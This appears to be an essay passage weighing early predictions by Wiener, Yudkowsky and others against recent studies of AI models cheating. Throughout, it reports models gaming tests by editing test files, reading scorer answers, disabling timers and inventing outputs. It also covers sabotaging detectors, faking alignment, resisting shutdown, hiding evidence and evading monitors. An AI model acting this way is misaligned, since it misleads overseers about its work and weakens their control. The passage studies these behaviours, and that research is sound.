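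Two years later the list had about 60 cases. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. In another case, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. *Specification gaming* also includes the boat, and treats its target points as a badly designed shaping reward. But by Clark and Amodei's account, the points were the game's own score, which makes the boat more like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt than like the bicycle.

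Krakovna and colleagues mainly argued that stating the task correctly can become more important as learning programs improve. A weak program may never find the trick with the block and may end up doing something closer to stacking, while a strong one can find intricate solutions that its designers did not foresee. The same ability produced Move 37, which surprised Go experts when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues conceded that they had no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones, since both kinds score well.

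### Winning by the rules as enforced

Wiener's 1960 war game example implies that a machine set to win will do so by whatever rules decide the result. To test this, researchers need a task in which those rules clearly conflict with the intended ones.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built such tasks from two standard collections of programming problems. Each problem has a written description and a set of tests that run the code and check its answers. Suppose the description asks for a function that doubles a number, and a test expects 4 when the function receives 2. In one version of each problem, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 5. Another version keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory one, so no ordinary code can pass both. An agent can pass either version only by violating the description. In the terms used for the pothole machine, V is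 whether the tests pass and U is whether the code does what the description asks.

A language model wrote the altered tests. For the larger problems, which involve repairs to real software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired code, and threw out any problem where either one passed. This left 349 of the larger problems and 103 short ones, each in both versions. The researchers told the agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

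OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the larger problems that had a single wrong test (about 265 of 349) and 2.9 per cent of the short ones (three of 103). Its results on the contradictory tests depended heavily on what Zhong and colleagues told it.

| Problems with contradictory tests | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Loose | 92% |
| Short | Strict: stop if a test is wrong | 1% |
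| Larger | Looser | 66% |
| Larger | Strict: stop if a test is wrong | 54% |
| Larger | Strict, with a phrase that ends the run and calls for a person | 9% |

Wiener predicted this outcome, but his mechanism is only partly present. The war machine's only purpose was its score. GPT-5, by contrast, was given written instructions that put the description above the tests, so its users stated the right purpose. Its drive to pass the tests presumably came from its training, which Zhong and colleagues did not examine. The effect of the wording is also evidence against a strictly literal machine, since a program that sought only to pass tests would have had no reason to stop when instructed to.

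*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises the objection that ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests look like mistakes, and that an agent that repairs a mistake and reports the repair has hardly cheated. Its own tasks are designed to look possible. In each one, the situation makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but there is a clue to some forbidden help. An agent is counted as cheating if it tries to use the help, whether or not it succeeds, but not if it merely notices the clue.

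One of their tasks is chess, the game Wiener used to introduce learning machines in 1954. Palisade Research had already shown in 2025 that language models sometimes cheat at chess, though *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes that experiment as a single toy setting. In CheatBench, an agent starts a game of chess or Go against another model from a favourable position, and a file shows how to reach a game-playing program that could choose the agent's moves. The figures below are cheating rates for five of the nine agents, the first two from Anthropic, the next two from OpenAI and the last from xAI.

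| Agent | Board games | Documents for clients | Software repairs | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 100% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 55% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 55% | 15% | 78% |

In Wiener's 1954 terms, the expectation that a player choose its own moves was a preference and not a constraint, because nothing prevented the agent from calling the other program. Phan and colleagues also tried adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for independent work. These reminders often lowered the rate of cheating considerably but did not eliminate it, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to do its own work.

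Some of the cheating at chess may come from a misunderstanding. An earlier experiment by another researcher asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues replaced that instruction with a request to show chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. An agent told to beat the best programs might reasonably assume that it is allowed to use one. Results from the first wording therefore partly reflect how agents interpret an ambiguous request, which makes them weaker evidence for Wiener.

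The table also shows that winning by the enforced rules is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted, but Claude had the same opportunities as Grok 4.7.

The evidence on whether more capable systems cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally did, but two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Phan and colleagues report that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks even when they found an opportunity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them trying to cheat, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI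 found no clear link with capability and thought that training methods, including those meant to improve behaviour, mattered a great deal. These results are compatible with the argument of Krakovna and colleagues, which concerns the ability to find loopholes, because a model may be able to find a loophole without exploiting it.

### Acting on the score directly

Lenat's credit-taking heuristic H59 (1983) and Yudkowsky's account of wireheading (2001) both suggest that a system that can change its own score may raise it instead of doing the task.

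Zhong and colleagues let the agents in ImpossibleBench read and change the test files, as programmers usually can. In the larger problems with contradictory tests, changing the tests accounted for more than 79 per cent of successful cheating by the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which left the tests unchanged and made the code return whatever answer a particular test expected.

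Only the first method alters the scoring, so it is the closer match to wireheading. The two methods need different defences. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, Claude Opus 4.1 lost its main way of cheating, but agents could still write code that catered to the tests. Lenat's protected meta-level had the same limit. Hiding the tests completely reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but it also made the agents worse at honest problems because they lost information they had been using properly.

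Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also looked for similar behaviour outside programming, in eight settings. In one, a model has to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file for one task is empty. The model's instructions describe a script that loosely checks whether every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the script, and invented a summary in the correct format, which was enough for a high score. The model gamed the check without tampering with the script, which worked as built.

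Another setting gives a customer-service model some influence over who rates it. The model must send every customer a ratings link at the end of the conversation, and the experimenters compare how often it omits the link for friendly and hostile customers. In an invented example, 50 friendly customers would each give five stars and 50 hostile ones would each give one. If everyone gets the link, the average is 3. If 40 of the hostile customers never get it, the average of the remaining 60 ratings is about 4.3. The average rises although nobody has received better service, much as H59 gained.

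All the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited their instructions at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

They also tested whether training on rewards is responsible. They took four pairs of models whose weights are available to researchers. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, partly with reinforcement learning on tasks that included maths and programming. The second model exploited its instructions more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. (An increase of 170 per cent would raise a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent.) The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained in this way. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the programming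 settings and by 43 per cent in the others.

Reinforcement learning provides the best evidence that an early author's mechanism is at work in present systems, at least in outline. It strengthens whatever earned reward, much as EURISKO favoured heuristics with high Worth however they had gained it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that models had exploited flaws in the programming tasks used to train them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list patching the task and its reward after each such discovery as one of the existing remedies. Lenat did the same when he inspected EURISKO's results and deleted bad heuristics.

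The experiment does not show which part of the training caused the increase. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see how the leading models were trained, so they could not tell whether reinforcement learning had rewarded exploits or had only taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Some of the models without this training were too weak to get through the harder settings, so they had no chance to cheat. Giving models more room to reason before acting raised the exploit rate only slightly, and it lowered the rate for every model in at least one setting.

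Yudkowsky's 2001 explanation went further than selection. He traced wireheading to a goal that refers to the record of success. The experiments can't confirm this, because they show what a model does and sometimes what it writes, but not what its goal refers to. After reinforcement learning, models more often wrote that they could get a high score without knowing the task. It is unclear whether they reasoned about this more than before or only wrote it down more often.

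The largest incident so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers.

### Learning the machine's method too late

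Wiener also warned in 1960 that people may understand a machine's method too late to correct it. The clearest recent evidence for this comes from people whose job was to measure a machine.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, measures a model by its 50 per cent *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes about half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it, which testers record first. METR (2026) reported in June that it could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how METR counted cheating.

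METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task forbade. In some runs, for instance, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
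|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The largest of these figures is at least 24 times the smallest. The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement, and noted that anything near 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable.

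How testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. In an invented example, a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 30 hours. It cheats in seven attempts, and of the other 13 it succeeds in seven and fails in six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 7 out of 20, or 35 per cent, and its time horizon is below 30 hours. If the tester drops the cheating runs, the rate is 7 out of 13, or 54 per cent, and the time horizon is above 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent.

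None of these methods shows how many of the seven tasks the model could have done honestly. Counting them all as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done some of them, but the estimate can still be too high, because any cheating the tester misses counts as success. Dropping the runs may remove the most useful data, since the model may cheat most on the long tasks, which are the most informative. METR had no data left for several of these. It relied instead on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks.

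METR disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. It said it had not changed its conclusions in response to their review. The figures are awkward for OpenAI, so the review is less likely to have softened them.

The outcome Wiener predicted appears here in a mild form. METR learned how the model had obtained some of its passes by examining the runs afterwards. But the mechanism he described, a machine that acts too fast for people to criticize it in time, is mostly absent. METR had the records and as much time as it wanted, and nothing irreversible depended on the score. The harm would have come from someone publishing the score without reading the records.

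*Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an April 2026 audit of 464 runs recorded as successes on a cybersecurity benchmark. The audit found that 16 of them, or 3.4 per cent, had succeeded by cheating. An error of this size hardly changes an average, but it matters because the scores did not distinguish those 16 runs from the other 448, and somebody had to go through the records to find them.

A case at AISI comes closer to what Wiener feared. AISI had made one test unsolvable by mistake. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that a model kept trying and attempted to reach the institute's own evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage but said the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. In Wiener's 1954 terms, a constraint protected AISI before anyone understood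 what the model was doing. A person who had to read and judge each step might have been too slow.

People can shorten the delay by having another model read the records as they come in. Zhong and colleagues tried this with two Claude models, which caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger ones. In one run that the monitor passed, the agent had defended code that contradicted the task by saying that it kept older software working. The researchers could not tell whether this was a deliberate excuse or a misunderstanding. The drop in detection suggests that the monitor is least reliable on the records that would also take a person the longest to check.

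A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect warning. According to Help Net Security, some models in AISI's tests wrote hardly any reasoning for the step in question, and others considered whether an action was cheating and did it anyway. Phan and colleagues describe a protein design task in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next step. A person reading along would have been reassured by that sentence and had no time to stop the next step.

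Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, that by November 2026 the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. By then METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

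METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured, because GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly obvious and OpenAI's monitoring had caught related incidents inside the company, which OpenAI had disclosed to METR. METR reasoned that worse tendencies, such as systematically pursuing power, would probably have been noticed too. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

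By this reasoning, a later model that shows much less misconduct may be behaving better, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR said that such a drop could make it more worried, partly because some of the incidents at OpenAI had involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. It thought that an ordinary test before release could not show which explanation was right, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

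## Early predictions that present systems contradict or leave untested

Wiener expected automatic machines to do what people literally asked for and ignore what they meant. Present language models usually understand what people mean, often even when they cheat.

### Cheating that the model disowns

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR counted how often OpenAI's o3 cheated on HCAST, a set of mostly software problems, and RE-Bench, a set of a few harder problems in AI research engineering.

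| Task set | Runs | Runs with reward hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 1,087 | 8 | 0.7% |
| RE-Bench | 128 | 39 | about 30% |

METR suggested that the rate was so much higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there. In one of these tasks, o3 had to make a piece of code run faster. Instead, its program got into the scoring program, found the correct answer the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled a step METR needed to time the run properly.

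METR wrote that models "disavow cheating strategies when asked". After o3 had cheated, METR asked it whether its approach fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no all ten times. So o3's failure did not come from misunderstanding what the user wanted, and a clearer account of the user's wishes would have given it little new information.

Taking instructions too literally does not explain o3's behavior either. When asked for faster code, o3 broke the timer. This satisfied the score but not the request, even on the most literal reading. The monkey's paw, by contrast, does deliver the two hundred pounds wished for.

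An answer given afterwards is weaker evidence about the run, because a model that can recognise cheating in a finished run may never have considered the question while it was working. METR's result rules out the explanation that o3 could not tell cheating from legitimate work, but it does not show whether that distinction affected what o3 did.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared o3 with four other models in four scenarios, most of them adapted from published tests. o3 cheated by far the most, often when its instructions forbade it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results and was also one of the five models tested, so its own low cheating rate deserves some caution.

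### Barnett's case against the older arguments

If models can correctly interpret what people mean, the older writers may have overestimated how hard it is to state a purpose. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, argues for this view. The essay discusses OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, and distinguishes three achievements that people often confuse.

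- **Understanding.** The machine can work out what people value, though it might lie about this or keep silent.
- **Specification.** People have something they can consult that gives the worth of any outcome, and that they could in principle connect to a machine as its goal.
- **Caring.** The machine acts on those values.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never thought understanding would be hard for a superintelligence, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about anything. His argument was about specification. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgement nearly as good as an ordinary person's. A city could ask such a model to score the four outcomes for its road machine. The model would very probably give a low score to the plan with the disconnected telephone, even though nobody had told it that telephones matter. People would then have, with almost no effort, a V much closer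 to U than a count of complaints.

Barnett then argued that MIRI had presented specification as a serious difficulty. In a 2017 talk, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares used the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse's broom floods the workshop. Soares called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. In a 2016 paper, Soares had written that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

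Yudkowsky replied that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He said that getting something into an AI's preferences is a different problem from getting it into its predictions. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes the preferences problem harder. An unreliable method of instilling values can go wrong in more ways when the values are numerous and intricate than when they amount to a single yes or no.

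Soares answered that the hard part of specification had always been finding concepts that remain good when a very powerful machine pursues them as far as it can, rather than working out what to do when a woman in labour needs to reach hospital and the car has a flat tyre. He doubted that people's answers to ethical dilemmas contain the information needed to find such concepts. He thought most of the difficulty lay in making an AI pursue any chosen goal at all, but explained that he had often stressed the fragility of human values because most audiences need to hear that point first.

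When Barnett asked for a prediction that could turn out false, Soares proposed training a model only on text up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only indirectly.

Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, argued that caring might be harder to produce than understanding. A machine that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about other subjects too, so experience tends to correct it. But a machine with the wrong preferences may predict economics or the movements of stars as well as any other machine. A participant called 1a3orn objected that designers can penalise wrong preferences. If half of the training examples reward considerate behaviour, training corrects inconsiderate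 behaviour just as it corrects false beliefs.

The objection holds for the examples, but somebody has to recognise considerate behaviour to reward it. Bensinger also pointed out that a machine with some other goal could still behave as its trainers wished because it had worked out that doing so would serve its own goal. Rewarding good behaviour would not penalise such a machine until it behaved differently.

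### What the older texts said

The texts written before 2009 support Yudkowsky on one point. Long before today's language models, he did distinguish between an AI knowing what its makers want and caring about it. In 2001 he said the central problem was building an AI that wants to learn Friendliness, and in 2006 he told Hibbard that a machine can distinguish two things without classifying them as its makers wish.

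The outcome pump in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" has no mind, so it cannot understand the son's wish or care about it. The son fails because he cannot write down everything he wants, which is a failure of specification in Barnett's sense. A reader who reviewed Barnett's essay found it implausible of Yudkowsky to deny that the story is a parable about AI. The golems of 2001 also fail because they do not understand their orders.

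The participants also disagreed about timing. In an old exchange, Yudkowsky had praised somebody's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, very little time would pass between the first machine that understood people's wishes and one that no longer needed their help. One participant objected that the remark implies only that superintelligence will arrive within a few decades of machines that understand language, which may still happen. MIRI's side conceded that it had not expected GPT-4's command of language so early.

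Barnett is therefore more convincing about what readers would have learned from the older texts, and about an ordinary person's standard of judgement, which is now easy to obtain. Soares's question about powerful machines is harder to settle. The translation experiment by Liu and colleagues gives his side a little support, because training on a trusted scorer made some faults worse. A scorer that is reliable on ordinary cases can fail on the cases a learner finds when it is trained to raise its score.

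In a restatement a year later, Barnett claimed more narrowly that language models usually carry out instructions as users intend, and do not take them to a rigid and extreme conclusion as the machines in the older thought experiments do. This is true of most requests, including more than 99 per cent of o3's HCAST runs. The claim holds much less reliably when a model can see how its work will be scored.

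### A goal other than the one rewarded

When Wiener wrote of "the purpose put into the machine", he assumed that the machine would pursue whatever purpose people put in. That assumption holds for his bottle factory. Even where he feared that designers would lose sight of a machine's reasons, he wrote of its "real tactical intentions", meaning the steps it takes rather than the end it serves.

Developers do not write a goal into a language model in this way. They adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces text that resembles its training examples and behaviour that earns reward. If the model ends up with anything like a goal, that goal is a by-product of these adjustments and may differ from the one the reward measured.

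Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. They rewarded the program for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

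Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a learner keeps its abilities in new circumstances but uses them for a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. The designers wanted the learner to get the coin and rewarded it for that, so V and U agreed, and the designers had met Wiener's demand to put in the purpose they really desired. But getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward in every training level. A similar ambiguity arises when Ng and Russell's method infers a person's reward from behaviour, but here the machine has to infer its own task.

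Langosco and colleagues found that the program did much better if a small share of the training levels had the coin in other places. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues took up the case where such levels are rare in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin is worth 10 points and lies away from the end in one training level in a thousand. A program that always runs to the end loses 10 points in that level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is

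10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 points per level.

Training that aims for the highest average reward may never correct such a small loss. The alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the highest reward possible in a level and the reward the program obtained. The program's regret is 0 in 999 levels and 10 in the other, so a trainer who looks for the level with the greatest regret will keep returning to the one that distinguishes the two goals.

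Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved, for their formal version of the problem, that goal misgeneralisation can persist after training that comes close to the highest average reward, but not after training that comes close to the lowest possible worst-case regret. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the behaviour that the theorem describes. Regret-based training can help only if some training levels separate the two goals, and a designer who has never thought of moving the coin may not produce any.

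The evidence on this point supports Yudkowsky's prediction better than Wiener's. Yudkowsky's smiley-face example and the tank story both describe a learner that fits its training examples with the wrong rule, and researchers have documented this failure in CoinRun.

Researchers have more trouble telling what a language model has learned to pursue, because they cannot simply move the coin. o3 may have learned to seek passing scores, which its training presumably rewarded, or a loose collection of habits that often produce them. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that human concepts may become tangled up with whatever drives an AI, but replies that caring "in exactly the right way is a narrow target". *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* examines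 the same fear, that training will leave models with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward and that will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. The essay takes the fear seriously but presents it as less worrying than Yudkowsky does.

The dispute is partly about how closely a machine's goals must match the intended ones. The CoinRun program's mistaken goal was harmless because it only made the program miss some coins. Present models are useful to millions of people, though no one has shown that they care about the right things in exactly the right way. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that small differences matter more as the machine becomes more powerful. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues gives reason to expect this, but ordinary use of present models cannot test it.

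### Misconduct that spread from cheating

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, which Anthropic published in November 2025, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. None of the early texts covered here appears to foresee the result.

1. The researchers took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat in programming tasks. One trick is to end the program early with the signal that means success, before any test can fail.
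2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training of its Claude models, choosing tasks that they knew to be open to these tricks.
3. They tested it throughout for kinds of misconduct that the training had never rewarded, such as sabotage, helping criminals, and pretending to share its developers' aims.

When the model learned to cheat during training, its scores for the other kinds of misconduct rose sharply. In one test, the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs, and the detectors it produced were 65 per cent as effective as those of a comparison model. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, half of its answers contained reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims.

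Standard safety training on human preferences fixed the model's behaviour in conversations that resembled the training, but the model still misbehaved in many tasks where it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers then changed one line of the model's instructions during reinforcement learning to say that reward hacking was acceptable. In one version, they asked it to cheat whenever it could because this would help them understand their training tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers call this method *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic said it had begun using it to train Claude.

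They attribute the effect to associations the model learned from human writing. In most texts, someone who cheats against instructions is also likely to lie and sabotage, so training that reinforces forbidden cheating may also reinforce lying and sabotage. When the instructions permit cheating, it no longer has that association. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not show that this is what happened inside the model.

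The tasks and rewards were the same with and without the extra line, and the model cheated almost every time in both cases. A machine whose only goal was V would have had no reason to behave differently elsewhere because of how somebody described its cheating. Yudkowsky's AI that came to value flashes because they accompanied thunder is perhaps the closest example in the early literature, since its values also spread by association. But that AI formed its association from events it had observed together, whereas this model seems to have learned its association from what people have written about cheats.

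The experiment made cheating unusually easy to learn. The researchers supplied descriptions of the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks worked, so the results do not show how often the same thing happens in normal training. The extra line leaves the code as bad as before, but it is useful against the side effects of exploits that developers have failed to find and remove.

When a language model finds an exploit that does little harm by itself, that may still be a reason to check how the model behaves in quite different work. Krakovna's examples and most of those from the 1990s give the impression that an exploit is a minor problem confined to one task, which ends when designers correct the reward and the robot goes back to playing soccer.

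### Claims beyond the reach of present tests

Nobody has built the machine described in the paperclip and Riemann examples. It would need one goal that never changes, enough ability to overcome human opposition, and the foresight to protect the goal from correction. Present models do not seem to have such a fixed goal. Strict instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short contradictory problems in ImpossibleBench, which would be strange in a machine with a single fixed aim. This is evidence against describing present models as paperclip maximisers, but it does not test what such a machine would do if somebody built one.

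Researchers have begun to test the narrower prediction that machines will resist being switched off. Palisade Research reported in May 2025 that o3 had interfered with a shutdown script in seven runs out of 100, although it had been told to allow the shutdown. o3 may have reasoned, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, that it could not finish its tasks once it was off, but then it would presumably have interfered far more often. Palisade suggested that training may have rewarded o3 more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions, in which case o3 would have treated the script as another obstacle.

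METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without people knowing about it. This finding comes closer than any earlier one to supporting the fear that machines might escape their makers' control. But METR qualified the finding with "plausibly" and "minimal", and starting such a group is far easier than keeping it running against people trying to stop it, let alone turning the Earth into computers.

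Good's claim about docility is also untested, because it concerns a long line of machines that each design the next, and people still take part in building every new model. Yudkowsky's belief that a well-designed AI would welcome corrections to its own goals has not been properly tested either, because nobody has built the goal system he described. A language model can produce statements that it welcomes correction, but the Anthropic experiment gives a reason not to rely on a model's statements about its goals.

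### Samuel on the programmer's intentions

Samuel was a better judge than Wiener of what computers would be able to do. In 1952 Wiener protested that people were not in sight of machines that could turn speech into writing, translate languages, and do the work of filing clerks and librarians without human help. In a draft of his comments on Wiener's paper, Samuel (1981) thought Wiener had been "too quick" to say so. Present systems do much of the work in all these areas.

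His claim, quoted by Today in Science History, that a machine has only its programmer's intentions and subsidiary ones derived from them has held up less well. Good (1962) soon challenged the related claim that only what somebody has put into a machine can come out of it. He thought clichés about what computers cannot do had "begun to wear thin" because programs had found some proofs better than those their programmers would have thought of.

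His example was the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. School textbooks usually prove it by drawing an extra line down the middle. The program instead compared the triangle with its own mirror image and showed that the two match, so the angles must be equal. This proof would have surprised most programmers, but it proved the theorem they had asked for. Samuel could say that the aim was the programmer's own and that the program's method was a subsidiary intention.

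The CoinRun program is harder for him to explain. Nobody specified running to the end of the level as a goal, and in the new levels it was not a way to get the coin. Sabotaging a detector also did not help Anthropic's model pass its programming tests.

Both programs came to behave as they did by following a learning rule that people wrote, which supports Samuel's view that no magic was involved. But defending his claim this way changes its meaning. A learning rule can explain how an aim arose without the programmer having intended it, just as a typing error can explain a wrong result. In Samuel's own program, learning changed the weights but not the aim of winning pieces, which he had set himself. His claim holds for machines like that, but not for machines that also learn their aims.

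None of these experiments shows that a machine has a will, and their results don't depend on it having one. They also don't refute Samuel's best argument, that people are responsible for what their machines do. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they chose the documents and the tasks. They also specified in advance a sentence about cheating at programming, which had a large effect on a different behaviour, sabotage.
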